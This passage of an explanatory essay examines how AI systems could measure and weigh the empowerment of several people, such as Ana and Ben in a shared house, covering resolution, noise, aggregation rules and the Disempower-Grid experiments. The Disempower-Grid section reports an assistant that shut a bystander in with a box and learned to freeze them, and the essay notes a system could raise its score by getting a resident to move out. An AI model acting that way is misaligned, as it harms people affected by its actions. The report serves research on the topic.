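Information theorists call this rate of growth the Rényi information dimension. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) defines it as the entropy of the rounded quantity divided by the logarithm of the number of bins per unit, in the limit of ever finer bins. The dimension can be a fraction. For example, if Ben leaves the thermostat at exactly 20 degrees half the time and otherwise sets it anywhere in its range, each halving of the bin width adds half a bit to his realized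 empowerment but a full bit to his capacity.

Suppose the outcomes in Ana and Ben's base model are bins of continuous quantities. Ana controls three quantities, each with a range of 2 units. Ben controls two, with ranges of 4 and 8 units. With bins one unit wide, Ana has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes and Ben has 4 × 8 = 32, which gives 3 and 5 bits, as before. After the bin width is halved k times, Ana has 3 + 3k bits and Ben has 5 + 2k.

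| Halvings (k) | Bin width | Ana | Ben | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | 3 bits | 5 bits | Ben |
| 1 | 1/2 unit | 6 bits | 7 bits | Ben |
| 2 | 1/4 unit | 9 bits | 9 bits | Neither |
| 3 | 1/8 unit | 12 bits | 11 bits | Ana |
| 10 | 1/1,024 unit | 33 bits | 25 bits | Ana |

Ana and Ben can do no more in the last row than in the first. The gap changes by one bit with every halving because Ana controls one more dimension than Ben, so it is undefined until someone chooses a resolution. With fine enough bins, the person who controls more dimensions always has more empowerment, however narrow the ranges. Even if each of Ana's ranges were a thousand times smaller, she would overtake Ben at the 32nd halving.

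No choice of resolution could give Ana fewer bits than Ben if she controlled everything he controls, over at least the same ranges, plus something else. But the size of her lead would still depend on the resolution.

Subtracting the growth doesn't help either. *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (2015) describes a correction that takes the entropy of the rounded quantity and subtracts d log n, where n is the number of bins per unit. The correction leaves Ana with 3 bits and Ben with 5 at every resolution in the table. But these are just their values for bins one unit wide. If the modeler had measured all the ranges in quarter units, the correction would leave 9 bits for both Ana and Ben.

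If two people control the same number of dimensions, halving adds the same number of bits to both, and the gap settles at the logarithm of a ratio of volumes:

log₂(volume of Ben's range / volume of Ana's range)

If Ana controlled two quantities with ranges of 2 and 4, her volume would be 8 and Ben's 32, so he would be 2 bits ahead at every resolution. Even in this best case, the comparison depends on how the modeler measures each quantity. Suppose Ana can set her monthly income anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000 euros, and Ben can set his anywhere from 10,000 to 12,000. Measured in euros, Ben's range is twice as wide, which puts him 1 bit ahead. But Ana can double her income, while Ben can raise his by only a fifth, so with bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, she is 1.9 bits ahead.

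This is consistent with the earlier point that renaming outcomes leaves capacity unchanged, because changing the scale also changes which incomes share a bin. Bins of equal width in euros have unequal widths on a logarithmic scale. If Ana and Ben control different kinds of things, there may be no common unit. For example, recording Ben's budget in cents instead of euros adds 6.6 bits to his measured empowerment but doesn't change Ana's, which comes from controlling the temperature.

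Where the bins begin and end can matter too. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the model rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have two possible outcomes at 1.5 but only one at 1.0. Similarly, if Ana and Ben can each raise or lower the temperature of their own room by 0.2 degrees, and the model rounds to the nearest degree, Ana could have one bit and Ben zero only because her room is at 20.5 degrees and his is at 20.

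The modeler can instead adapt the bins so that each contains about the same number of observations. Salge and colleagues warn that the bins must then stay the same throughout a comparison, and that bins with very few observations can make outcomes appear to depend on actions when they don't. If the system has seen a new resident take each of 30 actions only once, and each result fell into a different bin, it would credit that person with 4.9 bits even if the results were random.

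### Noise and the power limit

Adding noise is another way to limit how finely outcomes are distinguished. Without noise or bins, a person who can set a continuous quantity exactly has infinite capacity, because a single real number can hold unlimited information. Noise makes nearby outcomes overlap, so an observer can't reliably tell them apart, and it avoids the sharp boundaries of bins.

The simplest case is an outcome that equals the action plus random noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Its capacity is

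C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and P is the power, the largest average squared size that the model allows for the actions. If P is 15 times σ², the capacity is 2 bits, equivalent to four reliable options. Halving σ then raises it to 2.97 bits, almost the full bit that halving a bin would add. When noise dominates, the gain is smaller. If P is a tenth of σ², halving σ raises the capacity only from 0.07 to 0.24 bits.

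Modelers often invent the noise level in a simulation. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, added noise by hand to simulations of a pendulum, a bicycle and a two-link robot, and suggested interpreting it as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors. Every action appeared to have a distinct result when there was too little noise, and all the results blurred together when there was too much. They found suitable values by trial and error, separately for each system. This is workable for a pendulum because one can see whether the resulting controller balances it, but there is no similar way to check whether a noise level has given Ana and Ben the right number of bits.

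*C-STEP* (2026), a method for training mobile agents to act safely, includes an argument that the noise level need not matter to a single agent. If noise with the same standard deviation ε affects every state, capacity is the largest entropy the agent can give the outcome, minus log₂(ε√(2πe)). The subtracted term is the same in every state, so it cannot change which state is best. In a comparison between people, the terms cancel only if both people have the same noise and the same number of dimensions, because each dimension has its own term. Reducing ε to a tenth adds about 3.3 bits per dimension, or 10 bits for Ana's three quantities and 6.6 for Ben's two.

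The argument also assumes that the noise is small enough to leave out its own contribution to the spread of outcomes. When it isn't, the ratio of power to noise can affect rankings even for one agent. To see why, consider a person who influences several quantities at once. The standard calculation separates this influence into parallel channels, each with a gain gᵢ that expresses how strongly power comes through relative to the noise. It then divides the power among them to maximize

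Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), where the Pᵢ add up to P

Water-filling, the method for doing this, puts power into the strongest channel first. The return on additional power there diminishes, and once it falls to what the next channel offers, further power goes to both. With gains of 4 and 1, the first 0.75 units of power go to the stronger channel, and any further power is split evenly between the two.

The power limit can therefore determine who has more empowerment. Suppose Ben has one channel with a gain of 16 and Ana has two with a gain of 4 each.

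| Power limit for each person | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 2.04 bits |
| 3 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 10 | 4.39 bits | 3.67 bits |

At low power, Ben has more empowerment because his single channel is strong. At high power, Ana has more because she can divide her power between two channels, while Ben gets diminishing returns from one. Salge and colleagues observed a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum. Raising the power limit created a new peak of empowerment around the position where the pendulum hangs straight down, and an empowerment-seeking controller left it hanging there.

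Salge and colleagues say that they limited the average square of the actions only because this makes the problem tractable. For a robot arm, they would find minimum and maximum accelerations more natural, but they knew of no direct way to compute capacity under such limits in the general case. A person's power limit is even harder to interpret because it has to stand for some mixture of strength, money, time and attention. A modeler who sets a higher limit for Ben than for Ana has already decided part of the comparison.

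The method of Shah and colleagues brings these choices together in one formula. It starts from what would happen if nobody acted and approximates the effects of small actions as linear. A matrix F describes how strongly each action moves each part of the later state, and a sensor matrix M selects the tracked variables. The method adds observation noise with covariance Σ_z, which keeps the capacity finite, and gives each agent a power budget P. For a single agent, empowerment in bits is

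max over Σ_u of ½ log₂( |M F Σ_u Fᵀ Mᵀ + Σ_z| / |Σ_z| ), with trace(Σ_u) ≤ P

Here Σ_u describes how the agent varies its actions, and the vertical bars denote the determinant, which generalizes variance to several dimensions. Shah and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their values are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). With one action and one tracked variable, the formula reduces to the Gaussian channel above.

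Anyone who uses this formula to compare people should check that M and Σ_z are in the same units. Doubling a row of M without changing Σ_z has the same effect as halving the noise on that variable, which can add at most one bit. If a modeler converts a position from meters to centimeters in M but not in Σ_z, a person who controls that position can gain up to 6.6 bits.

With several agents, each one's actions count as noise for the others. The algorithm finds each agent's best way of varying its actions while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the results stop changing. Suppose Ana and Ben influence the living room temperature equally strongly, the noise variance is 1, and Ana's power budget is 3. If Ben never touches the heating, Ana has 1 bit of empowerment. If the modeler gives Ben a budget of 3 as well, each of them has 0.40 bits. If Ben's budget is 15, he has 1.12 bits and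 Ana has 0.12. Ana's empowerment therefore depends on how much power the modeler assumes Ben has.

An imperfect sensor can also keep capacity from growing with the time horizon. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) measured how many control signals an observer could distinguish through a noisy sensor, and found that this capacity stayed constant as the horizon lengthened. Including a realistic noise level, if there is evidence for it, can therefore prevent some of the unlimited growth that a noiseless model predicts.

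### Unlimited bits in a tiny region

Noise and bins make the number of bits finite, but most of those bits can still come from differences that don't matter. Ji and colleagues state this problem precisely in two propositions. The propositions build on the example in which each of K skills leads to its own state and the capacity is γ log₂ K, where γ is the discount factor.

Ji and colleagues show that capacity has no upper limit in a continuous world by replacing the K skills with a continuous range of skills from 0 to 1, each of which leads to a different state. If we divide this range into n equal parts, the final state shows which part the skill came from, unless the process stops at the start. Capacity is therefore at least γ log₂ n. Since this holds for every n, capacity is infinite.

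They then place all the destination states inside a ball of radius ε. This doesn't change the number of bits, because the formula counts the states and ignores the distances between them. But if a reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε, because two states in the ball are at most 2ε apart and the process reaches them with probability γ.

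With K = 1,024, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the person has 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 bits, yet the expected returns of any two choices differ by at most 0.019. If the distances are in degrees, this could be a heating dial whose 1,024 settings all produce temperatures within 0.02 degrees of each other. At the same discount factor, being able to lock or unlock the front door adds 0.95 bits, so the useless dial counts as much as ten independent locks.

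The result applies only to smooth rewards, but people often care about small physical differences. A door that is one centimeter ajar is not locked, and a safe opens at one number on its dial but not at the next. The modeler can handle these cases by defining distance so that "locked" and "ajar" are far apart. But that requires judging which differences matter, which can't be determined by counting distinguishable states.

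Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for bits when the list of states is finite. If every state has an independent random reward, a person who learns the rewards and then picks the best skill gains, on average, at least about a third of a unit of reward per bit, with rewards scaled to the number of states. The independence assumption fails for the dial, because it would mean that knowing how much Ana likes 20.00 degrees wouldn't help predict how much she likes 20.01.

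Even with a finite list, a person may control only things that don't matter to them. Ji and colleagues construct cases in which a person has arbitrarily many bits, but reward varies only with features that the person's choices do not affect. Ben might be able to set the hallway light to any of 1,024 colors when all he wants is for his back to stop hurting. His bits are real, because someone watching the light could learn which color he chose, but they don't help him get what he wants.

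### Senses, instruments or what people care about

In the original definition of empowerment, the agent's own sensors determine the resolution. For people, this would mean that two outcomes differ if the person can tell them apart. A modeler can test this, and it prevents the dial with 1,024 nearly identical temperatures from counting as 1,024 different outcomes. It also sets each variable's bin width to the smallest difference the person notices, which leaves the modeler less freedom to choose convenient units.

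But a standard based on the senses penalizes people whose senses are impaired. If Ana loses her sight, the lamps stop counting toward her empowerment, even though she still turns them on for guests. The standard also leaves out outcomes people can't perceive but have good reason to control, such as a carbon monoxide leak that a valve would prevent. Someone who signs a contract or votes may also never see most of the effects.

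Using the precision of the house's instruments is easier, because the data already exist. For a robot this may amount to the same thing, since its instruments are its senses. For people it is a poor measure of influence, because it reflects what the AI system can observe, which depends on who bought which equipment. If the thermometer in Ana's room reads to a tenth of a degree and the one in Ben's reads to half a degree, Ana can get 2.3 extra bits for the same control over the temperature. A person who refused sensors in their room would have less measured empowerment than one who agreed to constant monitoring.

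The results of Ji and colleagues support counting only the differences that a person cares about. This would treat all positions of the useless dial as the same outcome, but still count those of the carbon monoxide valve as different. This standard is the most demanding because it requires knowing what people want, which empowerment was supposed to avoid. Heitzig and Potham reduce that need by considering many goals that a person might have, including goals that change, but someone still has to list those goals.

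Counting outcomes as different only when a person minds the difference could also reward fussiness. If Ben minds every tenth of a degree and Ana minds only whole degrees, Ben gets 3.3 more bits than Ana from the same thermostat. He would have a reason to exaggerate, and someone who has learned to put up with a cold room would get fewer bits. A threshold based on how strongly each person minds would also require comparing the strength of their feelings, which is a long-standing problem with adding up utilities.

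For a shared house, the modeler should probably set thresholds for kinds of outcomes instead of for individual people, before calculating anyone's bits. The modeler might measure every bedroom's temperature in whole degrees and treat every outside door as either locked or unlocked. An exception would need a reason that the other residents could check, such as a medical condition that makes half a degree important. Evidence about what people can perceive can help set these thresholds, but it isn't enough on its own because some imperceptible differences matter.

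Using a shared threshold still requires choosing its value, and in the example of Ana's three quantities and Ben's two, that choice determines who is ahead. Ben leads by 7 bits to 6 if the smallest difference that matters is half a unit, but Ana leads by 12 bits to 11 if it is an eighth of a unit. When the evidence doesn't favor either threshold, the AI system has no sound basis for treating either person as more empowered.

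## Working out the weight each person receives

An AI system that serves both Ana and Ben will sometimes have to help one of them first, or take something from one to give more to the other. The formula it maximizes determines how it makes these choices, even if nobody wrote any weights into it. Ana's implied weight relative to Ben is how much the objective rises when she gets a given improvement, divided by how much it rises when he gets the same improvement. If a new door key raises the objective by 6 when Ana gets it and by 2 when Ben gets it, her implied weight relative to Ben is 3.

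### From an improvement to a change in the objective

An improvement affects the objective in two steps. The model of the person converts the improvement into bits, and the aggregation rule converts the bits into a change in the objective. For small improvements, the two steps multiply:

change in objective ≈ bits gained × slope

The slope is how fast the objective rises per additional bit for that person. Ana's implied weight relative to Ben is therefore

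(Ana's bits gained / Ben's bits gained) × (Ana's slope / Ben's slope)

The first ratio depends on the actions, horizon, tracked variables and resolution that the modeler chose. The second depends on the rule and, for some rules, on how many bits each person already has. The slope can change over a larger improvement, so it is safer to calculate the objective three times (as things stand, with the improvement for Ana, and with the same improvement for Ben) and divide Ana's increase by Ben's.

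In an equal-weight sum of bits, the slope is 1 for everyone, but "the same improvement" can still mean several things. Suppose again that Ana controls three quantities, each with a range of 2 units, Ben controls two, with ranges of 4 and 8 units, and the bins are one unit wide.

| Improvement | Gain for Ana | Gain for Ben | Ana's implied weight relative to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
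| One more reachable outcome | 0.170 bits | 0.044 bits | 3.8 |
| Twice the range for every quantity | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 |

The objective is the same in all three rows, so a claim that an AI system weights people equally is incomplete without stating which improvement is used to compare them. In a house, a practical choice is something the system could do for either person with the same amount of time or money, such as an hour of repairs or 100 euros' worth of equipment.

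### Adding bits multiplies options

Ana's 3 bits and Ben's 5 add up to 8 bits, which is log₂(8 × 32), or log₂ 256. A system that maximizes the sum of people's bits therefore maximizes the product of their option counts. With noisy channels, the same holds for the equivalent numbers of reliable options. Economists call such a product the Nash product. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, notes that a sum of logarithms ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product does.

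Multiplying options gives more weight per option to the person who has fewer. One more outcome for Ana raises the product from 256 to 9 × 32 = 288, and Ben would need four more to match that. But a system that maximizes the sum of bits could still leave Ana with a single outcome, and so with zero bits, if this gave Ben more than 256 outcomes.

### Changes of scale that leave the ranking intact

Many modeling choices add bits to people's numbers or multiply them by some factor. These changes matter only if they alter how the system ranks its options. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, describe how to check this with results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one decision. For each rule for combining people's numbers, they ask which changes to those numbers can never alter the ranking.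 They work with costs, where less is better, but the results carry over to bits with the signs reversed.

The table applies the check to four rules. The last is Heitzig and Potham's rule P, which the next part explains. "Product of bits" means multiplying the bits (3 × 5 for Ana and Ben), not the option counts.

| Change to people's bits | Sum | Minimum | Product of bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
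| Add the same constant for everyone | Intact | Intact | Can change | Intact |
| Add a different constant for each person | Intact | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply everyone's by the same factor | Intact | Intact | Intact | Can change |
| Multiply each person's by a different factor | Can change | Can change | Intact | Can change |
| Apply any other increasing function, the same for everyone | Can change | Intact | Can change | Can change |

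The second row shows why resolution affects the choices of a system that maximizes the sum less than one might expect. Halving the bins adds 3 bits to Ana's number and 2 to Ben's. If it adds the same amounts in every situation the system can bring about, the additions cancel when the system compares those situations. Ana's number may overtake Ben's, but that doesn't affect the system's choice. The additions no longer cancel if one option gives Ana control of a fourth quantity, because each halving then adds 4 bits to her number under that option and 3 under the others.

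Personal factors do affect the sum. If the modeler multiplies Ana's bits by a discount factor of 0.5 and Ben's by 0.95, doubling all of Ana's ranges adds 1.5 bits and doubling all of Ben's adds 1.9, so the system would help Ben instead of Ana. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) states that if a rule relies on a common unit, rescaling each person's numbers separately can change its ranking even though the underlying situation is the same.

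The minimum scores a situation by the person with the fewest bits. It ranks situations the same way whether the modeler uses bits or option counts, because it depends only on the order of the numbers. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) motivates this property with taxes, because one might want to judge a distribution of income without knowing which tax everyone will have to pay. But the ranking can change if the modeler adds different constants to different people's numbers, because this can change who has the least.

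The product of bits has the opposite strengths. According to the lecture notes, multiplying one person's values by the same constant in every possible outcome does not affect the ranking, so personal discount factors that act as multipliers have no effect on it. Adding a constant to everyone's bits, however, can change the ranking. If one option leaves two people with 1 and 9 bits and another leaves them with 3 and 4, the products are 9 and 12, so the second wins. After adding 10 bits to every number, the products are 209 and 182, so the first wins. The extra bits might come from a panel of ten light switches that the modeler had left out for both people.

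Shilov and colleagues also describe a version of the product that is unaffected by personal constants. It multiplies people's gains over a benchmark outcome instead of their totals. This works well if the system can help everyone at once. But if the benchmark is the present situation, any option that helps only one person multiplies that person's gain by zero, so helping only Ana would tie with helping only Ben.

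### Heitzig and Potham's rule

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham proposed combining people's power with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all people. I is a person's power in bits under the goal-based measure. It equals 3 bits for Ana and 5 for Ben if each outcome they can reach counts as one goal that they can attain with certainty. The parameter ξ (xi) is greater than zero and sets how strongly the rule favors people with little power. At ξ = 1, Ana contributes 2⁻³ = 0.125 to the sum and Ben contributes 2⁻⁵ = 0.031. The total is 0.156, so P is 2.68. Each person's contribution measures their lack of power, and at ξ = 1 it halves with every bit they gain.

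They derived this formula from axioms, of which three do most to determine how it treats people:

- Anonymity: P depends only on how many people have each amount of power, so exchanging Ana's and Ben's numbers leaves it unchanged.
- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, provided that the first does not end up below the second.
- Disempowerment focus: adding an all-powerful person does not change P.

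Under an independence axiom, people whose power is the same in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher. Together with anonymity and continuity, this means that the rule must add up some function f(I) over all people. Given the axiom about equal discounting described earlier, f can only grow exponentially, rise in a straight line, or level off toward zero as −2^(−ξI). The straight line gives the ordinary sum of bits. It violates inequality aversion because moving one bit from Ben to Ana leaves the total unchanged, and it violates disempowerment focus because an all-powerful person would make the total infinite. With the growing exponential, concentrating power would even raise the total, so only the third shape remains. The logarithm in front comes from a final axiom, that a single person's power in two independent parts of life adds up.

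The slope of P for a given person is ξ times that person's share of the total:

share = 2^(−ξI) / Σ 2^(−ξI)

At ξ = 1, Ana's share is 0.125/0.156 = 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, so a small gain in bits counts four times as much for Ana as for Ben. In general, the relative weight is 2 raised to the power of ξ times the difference in bits, so at ξ = 2 Ana's gain would count 16 times as much. As ξ approaches zero, the ranking approaches the one given by the sum of people's bits, and as ξ grows, it approaches the one given by the minimum.

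The weights are further apart per option than per bit, because an extra option adds more bits for someone who has few options. Removing one of Ana's 8 outcomes lowers P unless Ben gains at least 43. Under the sum of bits, 5 would be enough.

Anonymity applies only to the finished numbers, so the modeler can still favor someone. If the modeler starts recording which of 8 colors Ben has chosen for his desk lamp, Ben's number rises by 3 bits in every situation. At ξ = 1, this multiplies his contribution to the total by 1/8. Giving Ben's term an explicit weight of 1/8 would have exactly the same effect on the ranking, but it would violate anonymity.

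The rule also depends on whom the model includes. Adding a person increases the total, which lowers P, unless that person is all-powerful. If Ana lived alone, P would be 3 instead of 2.68. A system that counted only the people currently in the house could therefore raise P by getting Ben to move out. The sum of bits has the opposite problem, since it rises with every additional person who has any empowerment. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics and of who counts as human to arise when people apply their approach on a very large scale.

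### Protecting a person's last bit

Inequality aversion alone would still allow a large enough gain for some people to outweigh any loss for another, but P limits such trades. In a group where everyone has one bit, taking away one person's only bit always lowers P, however much the k others gain, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1 (Heitzig and Potham, Corollary 4.1).

With two people and ξ = 1, each initially contributes one half, so the total is 1. If one drops to zero bits, that person alone contributes 2⁰ = 1. The other person's contribution stays above zero however powerful they become, so the total exceeds 1 and P falls. With three people, the total starts at 1.5. If one loses everything, the other two can bring the total below 1.5 by gaining more than one bit each, so the guarantee no longer holds.

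A larger group requires a larger ξ. Protecting one person's last bit against four others with one bit each takes a ξ of at least log₂ 5, or 2.32. Against a million others, it takes a ξ of about 20, which gives a person with one bit less than another a million times the weight. A lower ξ is enough if the others start with more power. At ξ = 1, people with 5 bits contribute only 1/32 each, so it takes more than 16 of them to outweigh someone's last bit.

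Heitzig and Potham gave the same reason for choosing ξ = 1 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), where they considered one other person with at least one bit. They related the protection to minimal individual rights. In the 2026 paper, they concede that the inequality aversion in their axioms is "rather large" and that some people may find it extreme, but defend it on the same grounds.

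Economists have studied the same family of formulas for income. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) ask how much one person may have to give up so that another can become arbitrarily rich. If both start with the same amount, this family of formulas sets the limit at a fixed amount L, which is 1/ξ in Heitzig and Potham's notation. At ξ = 1, the limit is one bit whether the two people start with 1 bit each or 100, so a person with only one bit may have to give it up.

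The limit does not protect someone who starts with less than L, which Fleurbaey and Zambrano suggest may be a serious disadvantage of this family. If two people have half a bit each and ξ is 1, P rises when one of them loses everything and the other goes to 1.3 bits. Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose other formulas that protect a larger fraction of what a person has when that person has less, but they assume that the measure of income or advantage is already comparable between people.

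The formula for unequal starting points shows that, when ξ = 1, the system could never push anyone below P for the sake of the others. In the base model, P is 2.68, which corresponds to 6.4 outcomes, so neither Ana nor Ben could end up with fewer than 7. Ana could therefore lose at most one of her 8 outcomes, and Ben at most 25 of his 32.

Modeling the same abilities in finer detail can remove these protections. Suppose Ana and Ben each control only their own bedroom door, and the model records whether it is locked or unlocked. Each has one bit, and at ξ = 1, no gain for Ben can make up for taking away Ana's ability to lock her door. If the modeler replaces "unlocked" with 15 positions of the open door, each person has 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. Losing the ability to lock her door then leaves Ana with 15 outcomes and raises the total from 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.125 to 1/15 + 1/16 = 0.129. Giving Ben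 two more door positions, for 18 outcomes, would lower the total to 0.122, which more than makes up for Ana's loss.

Treating both people identically, as the modeler did in this example, does not preserve the guarantee. The corollary covers a drop from two outcomes to one, but in the finer model, losing the lock is a drop from 16 outcomes to 15. A footnote in the 2025 paper gives a similar exchange rate. If a person with many options loses one, an equally powerful person must gain at least two to compensate, or a person with twice as many options must gain at least five.

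Refining the model of only one person can have the same effect. Suppose both doors are again either locked or unlocked, but the model also records which of 8 colors Ana has chosen for her lamp. She now has 4 bits, or 3 if she loses the lock, while Ben has 1. The total before the loss is 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625. If Ana loses the lock and Ben gets a third outcome, the total falls to 1/8 + 1/3 = 0.458, so P rises. It rises only because the lamp colors count toward Ana's power, which makes the loss of her lock matter less in P.

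### One decision under several models

Suppose the AI system has time today to double the range of either every quantity Ana controls or every quantity Ben controls. The first option adds 3 bits for Ana, and the second adds 2 bits for Ben. Each row of the table gives the score for helping Ana, then the score for helping Ben. In the last row, the model includes only one of Ana's three quantities.

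| Model | Ana and Ben now | Sum | Minimum | P at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins one unit wide | 3 and 5 bits | 11 or 10: Ana | 5 or 3: Ana | 4.42 or 2.91: Ana |
| One halving | 6 and 7 bits | 16 or 15: Ana | 7 or 6: Ana | 6.68 or 5.83: Ana |
| Two halvings | 9 and 9 bits | 21 or 20: Ana | 9 or 9: tie | 8.83 or 8.68: Ana |
| Three halvings | 12 and 11 bits | 26 or 25: Ana | 11 or 12: Ben | 10.91 or 11.42: Ben |
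| Bins one unit wide, two of Ana's quantities untracked | 1 and 5 bits | 7 or 8: Ben | 2 or 1: Ana | 1.83 or 0.98: Ana |

Ana and Ben have the same house and the same abilities in every row. The sum favors Ana at every resolution, because her gain stays at 3 bits and Ben's at 2. It favors Ben only when the model leaves out two of Ana's quantities, because doubling the range of her remaining quantity adds only 1 bit.

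P and the minimum change with resolution instead. Under P, each halving cuts Ana's weight per bit in half relative to Ben's, from 4 to 2, 1 and then 1/2. Her implied weight for the whole job, which is the increase in P from helping her divided by the increase from helping Ben, falls from 7.4 to 3.0, 1.2 and then 0.5. Leaving out two of her quantities raises this whole-job weight to 14. She gains fewer bits from the job, but she appears so badly off that each bit counts for more.

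To maximize the sum, a system therefore needs to know how many bits each option adds or removes. Errors about things an option doesn't change cancel if those things are independent of the things it does change. A system that uses P or the minimum also needs a complete account of what each person already controls, including parts of their lives that the decision doesn't affect. If the modeler overlooks Ana's car, a system that maximizes the sum can still decide correctly about the heating, but one that maximizes P may give her too much weight.

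The product of bits favors Ana in every row of the table, but this isn't guaranteed. If Ana alone controlled five more two-way features, she would have 8 bits in the base model. Helping her would then score 11 × 5 = 55 and helping Ben would score 8 × 7 = 56, so the product would favor Ben.

These reversals are milder when the system does not always take the option with the highest score. Because the score may be wrong, Heitzig and Potham have their system choose each option with a probability that rises with its score. A parameter β sets how steeply it rises. If only the immediate result of the job matters and all the other parameters are 1, then at β = 1 the system helps Ana with probability 0.74 at the base resolution and 0.41 after three halvings. At β = 5, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.15. A lower β makes the choice less sensitive to the modeler's decision about bins, but also less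 sensitive to real differences between Ana and Ben.

Heitzig and Potham's full objective also combines P across time and uncertainty. Another parameter, η, gives more weight to periods when P is low, which can change which period the system tries to improve. Along a given course of events, η does not affect Ana's weight relative to Ben's at the same moment. That still depends on ξ and the difference in their bits.

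### Equal weights in the Disempower-Grid experiments

The experiments with a user and a bystander described at the beginning test implied weights in practice. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner first posted them in 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers* and revised the paper in 2026. In Disempower-Grid, their collection of small grid worlds, the user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square. In some worlds, they must first pick up a key. If they share a goal square, both can occupy it at once, so one person's success does not prevent the other's. Both people follow a fixed route-planning program, and the assistant does not know their goals.

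The assistant that served only the user sometimes disempowered the bystander needlessly. In one world, it shut the bystander in by pushing a box into a hallway, although moving aside would have left the user just as well off. In another world, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often during training. Yang and colleagues found similar effects when they replaced empowerment with the variance of the user's final positions, the number of states the user could reach or the entropy of those states.

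The empowerment figures depend on several modeling choices. By definition, realized empowerment depends on how each person actually acts, but the assistant doesn't know this, so the estimator assumes random actions. In each run, the person takes one action, then everyone moves at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. The estimator records only the cell where the person ends up. After many runs, it calculates how much information the first action carries about that cell, treating every first action as equally likely.

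The result is a lower bound on capacity. Yang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on realized empowerment, but realized empowerment can be lower than this bound, for example when someone takes the same route every morning.

Because of the random steps, this estimator also leaves out much of a person's influence. On the open grid described earlier, with five actions and three steps, a person has a capacity of 4.64 bits, but the estimate is 0.71. In a corridor where two of the five actions run into walls, the capacity is 2.81 bits and the estimate is 0.30. Differences like these can change a decision even with equal weights. Suppose the assistant can free a trapped user into a corridor, but only by moving the bystander from the open grid to another corridor and confining them there. Measured by capacity, the user gains 2.81 bits and the bystander loses 1.84, so the total rises. Measured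 by the estimator, the user gains 0.30 bits and the bystander loses 0.42, so the total falls.

Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximizes the equal-weight sum of the two estimates on 110 variations of one hallway layout, each with the key and goals in different positions. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. They designed the original layout to have a bottleneck, so the rate of 106 out of 110 doesn't show how often the problem would occur in other layouts.

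The gain in the bystander's empowerment mentioned earlier appeared in 52% of the 106 layouts. Across all 106, the bystander also earned significantly more reward under joint assistance than with an assistant that served only the user, while the user earned less. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examine more closely, both people still had more empowerment and reward under joint assistance than with an assistant that acted at random.

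Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on which weights are right. The original version of the paper treats the loss as a drawback, since the assistant is there to serve the user. The revision adds that an assistant that accepts this loss "may in some sense be better aligned with broader societal values". Yang and colleagues say the answer depends on normative assumptions about whose interests the assistant should serve, and they leave the question to future work. Equal weights were a natural first choice for the experiment, but the results don't show that they are right.

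Yang and colleagues also doubt that the joint objective would work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take. That may be realistic for the residents of a house but not for visitors or people in a hospital corridor. If the model leaves out a visitor's actions, it also leaves out the bits that the visitor could lose. Suppose a visitor uses a walking frame, and the model does not include using the ramp at the back door among the visitor's actions. The assistant could then block the ramp with a delivery without lowering the joint objective, even though the formula gives the visitor's empowerment the same weight as everyone else's.

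## Deciding what comparison between people can be justified

Suppose everyone accepts the base model, in which Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 5. People might still draw very different conclusions from these numbers:

- Ben can bring about more distinguishable outcomes than Ana.
- Ben has more freedom, or more power, than Ana.
- An AI system should treat a bit for Ana and a bit for Ben as equally important.

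The conclusion about distinguishable outcomes concerns a physical quantity, and it holds if the modeler got the facts right and described Ana and Ben over the same period of time, tracking the same variables at the same resolution. The conclusion about freedom also needs a theory of freedom in which choosing between two lamp colors counts as much as choosing whether to leave the house. The conclusion about equal importance needs a moral premise as well. One of Ben's bits might be control over the lock on Ana's bedroom. Someone who agrees that this adds to Ben's power may still want the system to take that control away from him.

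Economists have argued about similar conclusions for almost a century, with utility in place of empowerment.

### The dispute over comparing utility

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, attacked a popular argument for redistribution. The argument was that people value each additional pound less the more they have, so a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and transferring it to the poor person raises total utility. Robbins accepted that a single person's choices can show diminishing value, but denied that we can infer anything from this about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

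To show the difference, Robbins imagined two observers who disagree about whether a person, A, prefers one good to another. They can settle this by asking A or watching what A does. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. A blood test doesn't help either, because it doesn't measure satisfaction. If someone insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction as everyone else from the same income, Robbins could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. He concluded that such comparisons are "essentially normative".

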